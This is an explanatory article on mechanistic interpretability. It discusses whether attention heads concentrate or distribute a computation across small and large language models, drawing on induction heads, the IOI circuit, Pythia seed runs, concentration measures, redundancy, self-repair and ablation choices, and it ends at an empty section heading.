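# Whether small and large language models spread a shared computation over attention heads or concentrate it in a few, and how training seeds affect the answer

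## Attention heads, training seeds and the question at issue

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how each component of a trained neural network contributes to its outputs. They usually study the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It contains many small parallel units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many of the field's findings describe what particular heads do.

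Some of these statements compare models of different sizes. Suppose a team finds that a small language model and a large one both follow the same rule, such as continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The team then switches off attention heads and measures the effect. The small model keeps following the rule until a dozen heads are off, while the large model stops after losing one. The team concludes that large models concentrate this computation and small models spread it out, but it has tested only one training run of each size.

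The conclusion does not follow yet, because the two models differ in the random choices made during training as well as in size. The gap of eleven heads is therefore the sum of the gap between a typical small model and a typical large one and whatever these two training runs happened to add. If retraining the small model gave anything from one head to fifteen, a gap of eleven would be unremarkable. If retraining always gave eleven to thirteen heads in the small model and one or two in the large one, the same gap would be good evidence that size has an effect. The team cannot tell which case it is in, and testing the same two models on more prompts will not help, because that would only measure those two models more precisely.

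Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied repeated training runs in *PolyPythias* and warn that "conclusions drawn from single training runs may be misleading or incomplete". Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that attention heads in the middle layers often lack a close counterpart when the same model is trained again.

### What an attention head computes

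*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how a transformer works. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer usually contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

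Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head then works in four steps.

1. It multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The weights are the head's attention pattern.
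3. It averages the values with those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds this to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. Two heads can have identical attention patterns and write different things, so an attention pattern alone does not show what a head does.

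The heads of a layer run independently, and their outputs add up. Textbook descriptions obscure this because they stack the results of all heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are algebraically the same. Because the outputs add, a layer can concentrate a computation in one head or spread it over several. If one head writes a certain vector, or ten heads each write a tenth of it, the residual stream ends up the same and every later layer receives the same input. Heads can also write in opposite directions and partly cancel.

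### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a part of the model that suffices for some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define it as the subgraph responsible for that behaviour, in a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. They test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how well the model still performs.

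Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The simplest method is to replace the component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant. They therefore replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes only what varies across those sentences, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes.

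A third method replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. Wang and colleagues use a refined version, path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen paths through the model. This can separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. "Switching a head off" can therefore refer to several different experiments, which may give different counts of the heads that matter.

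### Two running examples

The induction circuit is the simplest circuit that involves more than one head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. This requires two heads in different layers.

The earlier head, a previous-token head, attends at each position to the token just before and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The position that holds B therefore also contains the information that A came before it. The later head is the induction head. When A appears again, its query at the new position matches keys that encode a preceding A, so the head attends to B. Its value and output matrices then copy B towards the output. The previous-token head contributes only to the induction head's keys, but the match could not occur without it.

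*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a testable definition of an induction head. The test feeds the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats it, so memorised phrases can't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large models with MLPs. This difference matters when comparing small models with large ones.

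Indirect object identification (IOI) is a larger example. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Over 100,000 such sentences it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes:

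- Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous-token heads and induction heads reach the same result by another route. A previous-token head leaves information about "John" on the following word, "and", and an induction head at the second "John" attends there.
- Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next class of heads away from "John".
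- Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name-mover heads write against the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction and limits the cost of mistakes.
- Eight backup name-mover heads do not normally move the right name to the output, but take over when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that backup heads took over when they ablated all three name movers at once, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. That experiment alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, but path patching had identified them as the heads with the largest positive direct effect. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

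All of these results come from one trained model. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium. They found that a small set of heads directly influenced the logits there too, but not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested to the researchers a more complex mechanism. With only one training run of each model, we cannot tell whether this difference is due to size.

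### What a training seed fixes

Training a language model involves chance in at least two places. The weights start as random numbers, and the training text arrives in a random order. A computer draws both from a pseudorandom generator, and the training seed is the number that starts this generator. Train again with the same architecture, data and settings but another seed, and the result is a refit: a different network that could just as well have been the original. (Studying a finished model involves chance too, for example in which prompts a researcher draws. The number behind those draws is the analysis seed, and changing it says nothing about how another training run would have turned out.)

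What a seed controls depends on the training software. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the seed sets the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Their code shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed divides the same collection of text into different sequences.

Using the same seed number for a small and a large model does not remove chance from the comparison. Both models can be trained on the data in the same order, but they cannot start from the same initial weights, because their matrices have different shapes.

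### Why a head's number means nothing in another run

Researchers label heads by layer and by position within the layer, as in "layer 3, head 1". The layer is a real property of the head, since a head in layer 3 reads what the earlier layers have written. The position within the layer is only an index. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* makes the point in one line of algebra: the output of an attention layer with $h$ heads is the sum

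$$\text{head}_1(X) + \text{head}_2(X) + \dots + \text{head}_h(X),$$

and, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) spells out, exchanging the four matrices of one head with those of another only reorders the terms. The model's output does not change for any input. A layer of 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent numberings.

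Nothing in ordinary training favours one of these numberings. Every head in a layer gets its initial weights from the same distribution, so head 9 could just as easily have learned what head 1 learned in a given run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concludes that there is no intrinsic reason to expect layer 3, head 1 to perform the same function in two models, even if they share the same architecture and data.

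*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a two-layer model without MLPs, in which heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads and heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. These labels apply to one training seed. The study includes three more models, trained with different initial weights and a different data order, and the first model's labels are no reason to expect an induction head at 1:6 in any of them.

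Comparing refits therefore requires working out which heads correspond. Merging separately trained transformers into one raises the same problem. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the features of every head in one model with those of every head in the other and searches for the best overall pairing. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also estimates which heads match as part of aligning two models.

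Raw weights are not enough to compare even two heads, because multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensating in the key matrix changes the weights but leaves the attention pattern exactly the same. Comparisons across refits are therefore better based on where heads attend, what they write, and how removing them affects the model.

The number of heads a model needs for a task does not depend on how the heads are numbered. The claim that a model needs one head therefore means the same thing each time the model is retrained, though it may be true in some runs and false in others. A label such as "layer 3, head 1" identifies a particular head only within a single run.

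### Pythia and PolyPythias

Separating the effects of size and seed requires models that differ in size and as little else as possible, with several training runs at each size. The Pythia models come closest to differing only in size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens in the same order and released 154 checkpoints (saved states from initialisation to the end of training) for each. Models with 14 and 31 million parameters were added later. The original suite has one run per size. A second set of models, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, does not count as another seed because its training data differ.

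For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the five existing models, these 45 runs make fifty, or ten per size. The paper calls the original run seed 0, although the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* gives that run's actual seed as 1234. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the lack of extra seeds above 410 million parameters to the cost of computation.

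| Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Dimensions per head | Seeds released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 32 | 10 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 | 10 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 1 |
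| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 | 1 |

The totals and the dimensions per head are calculated from the published layer counts, head counts and model widths. Models in this family differ in shape as well as parameter count. The 1B model has a third as many heads as the 410M model, and each head is four times as wide. If a task used fewer heads at 1B, the cause could be the model's shape rather than its parameter count. The 31M and 70M models allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of layers and heads and differ only in width.

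There are six further runs at 160 million parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that hosts the models, says they separate the two sources of chance, with three changing only the order of the data and three changing only the initial weights. At 410 million parameters, the training loss of seeds 3 and 4 spiked, and they ended with markedly worse scores than the other eight seeds, so including them in a comparison may change the measured spread at that size.

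Repeated runs of much larger models exist. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from a different seed, but the checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

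## When two models perform the same computation

Before comparing how two models spread a computation over their heads, a researcher has to establish that both perform the same one. If the small model continues a repeated pattern by one rule and the large model by another, a count of twelve heads against one compares two different things, and more training seeds won't repair that. "The same computation" can mean at least four things:

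- **Same outputs.** The models give the same answers on the task.
- **Same algorithm.** They reach those answers through the same intermediate steps.
- **Same kinds of component.** The same types of part carry out each step, for example a previous-token head followed by an induction head.
- **Same place.** Those parts sit in the same layers, or at the same relative depth.

Each level is more demanding than the one above it, and models can agree at one and differ at the next.

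### From equal accuracy to equal algorithms

The clearest examples of networks that reach equal accuracy with different algorithms were built for the purpose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One algorithm sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hard-coded six such algorithms as transformers and derived 100 variants from each. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so a network's accuracy is almost no evidence of which algorithm it uses.

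Networks that learn from data may differ in the same way, although the best-known example is now in dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 59. The networks usually placed each number on a circle, at angle $wa$ for the number $a$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. A network can then add the two angles, as on a clock face. The alternative is to average the two points and work out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence "Pizza". For a candidate answer $c$, the two methods give the logits

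$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. Trained networks use several circles with different values of $w$, which compensate for one another's errors, so Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time. A network with constant attention failed completely at certain values of $a-b$, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on $a-b$. On one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.18% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75.41%.

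Two later papers with overlapping authors reject the conclusion that these are different algorithms. For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded trained Clock and Pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure that covers both. It resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct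 one.

Whether the two networks share an algorithm thus depends on how detailed the description is. Both narrow down the answer using several frequencies, but Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in how their logits depend on $a-b$. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. A claim that two language models follow the same rule is ambiguous in the same way unless it names the steps that must match.

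### The same algorithm in different parts

McCracken and colleagues found their general procedure in both transformers and plain multilayer networks, which have no attention heads. We therefore can't compare how the two kinds of network distribute the algorithm over heads. Language models could show a milder form of this problem. If a large model uses its MLPs for part of what a small model does with its heads, the large model will need fewer heads even if its attention is no more concentrated.

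Models can also use the same algorithm with different numbers of components. Sun and Toneva cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that Pythia models of all sizes use a consistent algorithm for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but larger models need more components. The location of the components can vary too, even between training runs of the same model. Trott found that in Pythia 14M, the heads attending most to the previous token tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

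### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains match cell for cell. They compare cells by function, connections, gene expression and other properties. Trott proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for circuits. The example claims below apply his templates to induction heads and are only illustrations.

| Axis | What has to match | Example claim |
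|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every model tested has induction heads |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | Induction heads form after about 2 billion tokens in every model |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth | Induction heads sit halfway through the layers in every model |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Induction heads sit in the layer after the previous-token heads in every model |
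| Configurational | Its geometry in the space of weights or activations | The weights of induction heads fall in the same region in every model |

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because earlier studies support the first four kinds of match. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated the fifth kind for these heads.

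He argues that only the functional axis is probably strictly necessary to say that two circuits implement the same function. Different systems often achieve the same end by different means, as in evolution, so two circuits could do the same job while forming at different times and in different layers. A match on several of the other axes still makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and another difference between the models may explain a mismatch.

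Trott gives the example of a functional criterion under which two circuits match if knocking out each one changes behaviour in similar ways. To compare how concentrated the circuits are, researchers have to knock out the whole of each circuit. A researcher who knocked out only the name movers in GPT-2 small, and their counterparts in a model without backup heads, might conclude that the two models compute different things when they differ only in redundancy.

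The axes rest on the assumption that findings about one model should carry over to others. One objection is that interpretability may be *idiographic*, describing individual cases, rather than *nomothetic*, searching for general laws. Trott concedes that generalisation would then not be a concern, but replies that the field appears to seek general laws, since identifying "universal" circuits is one of its high-level goals. He also quotes Olah and colleagues (2020), who hoped for a "periodic table" of features that researchers could catalogue once and find again in other models. Without such a table, researchers might have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

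The objection does describe much of current practice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that most circuit analyses study a single model, and that companies' needs and worries about advanced AI lead the field to focus on explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. A company that has to answer for one deployed model may need exactly that kind of explanation. But the claim that large models concentrate this computation is about a class of models, so anyone who makes it has to show that it generalises across that class.

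Trott also answers two practical objections. The first is that automated tools might soon find the circuits of any new model directly, which would reduce the need to extrapolate. He thinks researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble each other or differ. The second is that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints. Trott accepts that this makes generalisation hard to study, but he doesn't think it makes the question less important.

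### Strong and weak universality

Olah's periodic table depends on the universality hypothesis, that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split this hypothesis into two forms. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

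Under strong universality, a model retrained with a new seed should contain the same circuit as the original apart from the numbering of its heads, so one run would be enough to characterise a model size. Under weak universality, the retrained model could follow the same rule with three heads where the original used one. If "trained in similar ways" includes models of different sizes, strong universality also implies that a small and a large model have the same circuit, and a real difference in concentration would be evidence against it. Weak universality allows the two models to differ, even for reasons unrelated to size.

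Chughtai and colleagues tested this on group composition, in which a network receives two operations, such as two reorderings of five objects, and predicts the result of combining them. They concluded that all their networks turned the operations into matrices and multiplied them. Several distinct sets of matrices work for this. Over 50 seeds, networks of the same design differed in which sets they learned and in how many, most often two but sometimes more. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, and concluded that understanding behaviour across networks requires interpreting more than one.

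Later work has challenged the shared algorithm itself. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group, which refuted the claim that networks universally learn matrix multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues had checked their account against logits, embeddings, neurons and ablations. If that much evidence on a toy task can support the wrong algorithm, the claim that two language models "follow the same rule" needs its own demanding test.

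### Formal tests of equivalence

One family of tests starts from a hypothesis about which algorithm a network uses. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first summing the first two. Researchers can run the network on 1+2+3 and on 4+5+6, then copy the activations thought to hold 4+5 from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9+3, or 12. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies this procedure, called an interchange intervention, to language tasks. It counts a pair of inputs as a success when the intervention has the same result in the network and in the algorithm. The proportion of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy.

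The relevant activations don't have to line up with individual neurons, so the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns a rotation of the activation space that maximizes this accuracy. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends the idea to pairs of networks. It learns a rotation for each network, transfers information from one to the other, and checks whether the resulting behaviour matches what that information should produce.

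A high score is necessary but not sufficient to show that two models perform the same computation. Sun and Toneva cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), which found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A match is also very weak evidence if the search for it can use any mapping between the network and the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva's own test does not require anyone to state the algorithm. They call a description of a model's algorithm an interpretation, and any model it fits an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list all implementations, so their procedure, Congruity, samples them:

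1. For each of the two models, make a variant by altering components that play no part in the task. The variant should still have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the first model's internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second model. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of representations into the other and back.
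3. Repeat the check from the second model's side.
4. Do this for $n$ rounds, count the number $s$ of checks in which the model's own variant was at least as close, and compute $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the algorithms differ, each model should always be closer to its own variant. Both checks then succeed in every round, so $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If the algorithms are equivalent, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1.

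Among the 600 networks with known algorithms, pairs with the same algorithm scored high, even though the variants ranged from two to six layers and from two to eight attention heads. The score averaged 0.43 within the group of four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between these and the two that look for duplicates. This suggests that a test can recognise one algorithm in networks of quite different shapes, which is encouraging for comparisons of concentration. However, Sun and Toneva trained the variants to respond to interventions as the hard-coded originals did, and networks that learn a task freely may be harder to classify.

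Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the IOI task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. They conclude that Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 160M are equivalent on this task, so interpreting the smaller one would be enough. That conclusion may be premature, because models in one family also share training data, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The result also applies only to the particular trained models compared, not to all models of those sizes.

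### What a shared rule has to pass

A claim that a small and a large model share a rule should pass three checks before anyone compares how many heads carry it.

First, both models must succeed at the task. If the small model often fails, the effects of its attention heads may look spread out only because it has no working circuit.

Second, the two models must generalise alike to held-out cases. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained memorised the training examples early and only much later answered new ones correctly. A network that has memorised the answers looks the same on the training examples as one that has learned a rule. For induction, suitable new cases would include random tokens, longer gaps between repetitions, and tokens that occurred twice with different successors. The two models should make similar mistakes as well as similar correct predictions.

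Third, they must respond alike to interventions on the rule's variables, since two different algorithms can both give the right answer on every input. For example, if a text contains "A B", later "E D", and finally "A" again, the induction rule predicts B. A second text has "E B" and "A D" in those places. If the information about the preceding token is copied from the B and D positions of the second text into the same positions in the first, the rule predicts D instead. If one model switches to D and the other still predicts B, they do not share the rule.

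The copying should take place in the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are already added together, rather than in the output of a chosen head. Intervening on a single head would favour a model that uses only one, so the check would depend on an assumption about how concentrated the computation is.

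## What it means for a computation to sit in one head or in many

Once two models have passed these checks, a researcher can compare how they spread the rule over their heads. The researcher usually starts by ablating each head alone and recording the share of task performance that the model loses. Suppose four heads matter in each model, with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in model A and 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in model B. The rule is more concentrated in model B, but how much more depends on the measure of concentration.

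### Four measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top head's share, the largest effect divided by the sum of all effects. It is 40% in model A and 70% in model B. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports this share for small transformers that add numbers. With an ordinary MLP, the top head supplied about 29% of the attention heads' contribution to the correct middle digits, close to an even split. With a narrow MLP, its share rose to 57%, so a change outside the attention layers can alter how concentrated the heads' contribution is. The study ranked the heads within each training run before averaging over runs, because head numbers do not correspond across runs.

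Heads-to-80% is the number of heads a researcher must ablate, most important first, to destroy 80% of performance. If the effects add up, this number is three for model A (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9) and two for model B (0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8). The threshold is arbitrary, and at 81% the number would be three for both models.

The effective number of heads uses the whole list of effects $e_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

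The effects sum to 1 in both models, so the numerator is 1. For model A, the denominator is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which gives 3.3 heads. For model B, it is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, which gives 1.9. Physicists call this formula the participation ratio. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) also reports participation ratios, but they describe each head's output, not the number of heads.

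Circuit size at fixed faithfulness is the number of heads in the smallest circuit that preserves, say, 80% of performance when the researcher ablates everything else. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual formula for the percentage preserved:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

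Here $M$ stands for the full model's logits for the right and wrong names, and $F$ for those logits after the ablation. Nobody can test every subset of 144 heads, so a published circuit size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

These measures can disagree even when the effects add up. If one model has effects of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has one effect of 0.4 and sixty of 0.01, the top head's share is 40% in both. Heads-to-80% is 3 in the first model and 41 in the second, but the effective number rises only from 3.6 to 6.0 because squaring the effects makes the small ones count for almost nothing. Heads-to-80% is therefore better for studying the many minor heads, and the effective number is better for studying the major ones.

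The formula can also give meaningless results when some heads have negative effects. Some heads, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, make the correct answer less likely, so ablating them improves performance. With effects of 1 and −0.5, the formula gives an effective number of 0.2 heads. Taking absolute values gives 1.8, but the measure then counts heads that influence the task in either direction. Researchers should say which version they used.

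### Distribution and redundancy in a two-head example

The calculations so far assume that the effect of ablating two heads together equals the sum of their separate effects. This is often false. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can combine, called ADDER, OR and AND gates. The table applies them to a model in which only two heads matter.

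| How the heads combine | Loss from ablating one | Loss from ablating both | Effective number | Heads-to-80% | Smallest circuit that keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half (ADDER) | 50% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 heads |
| Either suffices (OR) | 0% | 100% | undefined | 2 | 1 head |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 | 2 heads |

The computation is distributed in the ADDER case, where each head does part of it, and redundant in the OR case, where either head can do all of it. A researcher who ablates one head at a time in the OR case finds no effect and may conclude that neither head matters, but ablating both shows the whole effect. The smallest faithful circuit for the OR case is also misleading, because it contains only one head and doesn't show that the other can do the same computation.

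The AND case resembles the induction circuit, where the previous-token head and the induction head each depend on the other. If a model has only one of each, ablating either breaks the rule, so heads-to-80% is 1 even though the computation needs two heads. A low count can mean that one head performs the whole computation, or that several heads work in sequence and none has a backup.

Testing heads in pairs would reveal a redundant pair, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Testing every pair would still miss a task that any one of three heads can do. Chen and colleagues use a method that takes less compute and combines two kinds of intervention. *Noising* runs the model on a normal input and replaces a component's output with its output from a corrupted input. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted input and restores a component's normal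 output. If either of two heads suffices, restoring one recovers the full effect. If both are necessary, restoring one recovers nothing, and if each supplies half, it recovers half.

According to Chen and colleagues, noising alone cannot recover complete OR gates, and denoising alone cannot recover complete AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. A search for the smallest faithful circuit needs to keep only one branch of each OR gate, and the choice of branch can be arbitrary. Two searches may therefore return different circuits from the same model, so a researcher comparing models trained with different seeds could mistake such a difference for an effect of the seed.

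### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy in real models is more complicated than an OR gate, because a spare head may be almost inactive until another head fails. The best-known example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the ablation of the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The logit difference again fell only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

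Single-head scores are a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues rated each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 50%. Single-head ablation scored 60%, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 67%. Their own method scored 94%. It ranks heads by how much removing the name movers increases the effect of ablating each head. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant head on every single-head measurement of the intact model.

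This method requires a list of the main heads. It also worked less well outside the documented circuit. Its rankings agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. A researcher who applies it to an unfamiliar model should still confirm the result by ablating the suspected backups together with the main heads.

Backups are one form of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablated component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as a head's direct effect minus the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found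 self-repair on ordinary text in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect.

Self-repair does not always mean that another head can do the job. Rushing and Nanda identified two other causes:

- **Normalisation.** Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. By a rough estimate, this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.
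- **Erasure.** Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Heads can produce a similar effect in different ways. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when the name mover heads are removed in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the backup heads attend more to the correct name, while the negative heads attend less to it and so suppress it less.

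McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that one attention layer can compensate for another even in models trained without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as the cause of self-repair, therefore cannot fully explain it.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging to the search for circuits than it might seem, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out after partial repair. Measures of concentration are more vulnerable because they depend on the size of each effect. Suppose later components repair 70% of the loss from model B's top head and none of the other losses. The measured effects become 0.21, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number rises from 1.9 to 3.5. Model B now looks slightly more distributed than model A, although its heads do the same things as before.

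Researchers cannot correct for this with a fixed percentage, since the amount of repair varies between heads and models. They can measure the repair by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation, or by ablating groups of heads. The problem may be smaller for induction than for IOI, because Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

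### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The count of heads also depends on the value that replaces a head's output. Miller and colleagues point out that mean ablation and resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output on another input, preserve whatever is constant across the chosen inputs, while zero ablation removes it.

In the IOI task, for example, a researcher might average a head's output over sentences that have the same structure but different names. A head that signals "a name comes next" would still do so under mean ablation, so it would not count as important. Zero ablation would remove that signal, which could raise the number of heads counted. Both counts can be correct, because mean ablation identifies the heads that help the model choose between the names, while zero ablation identifies those it needs to complete the sentence at all. Miller and colleagues compared the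 procedures of seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two were the same, so circuit sizes from different papers are rarely comparable.

Zero ablation also disturbs the normalisation step most. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, and found that the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last attention layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. A sensible comparison of model sizes would use mean or resample ablation with the same inputs for both models, and check whether the conclusion holds when the method changes.

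### Before or after the output projection

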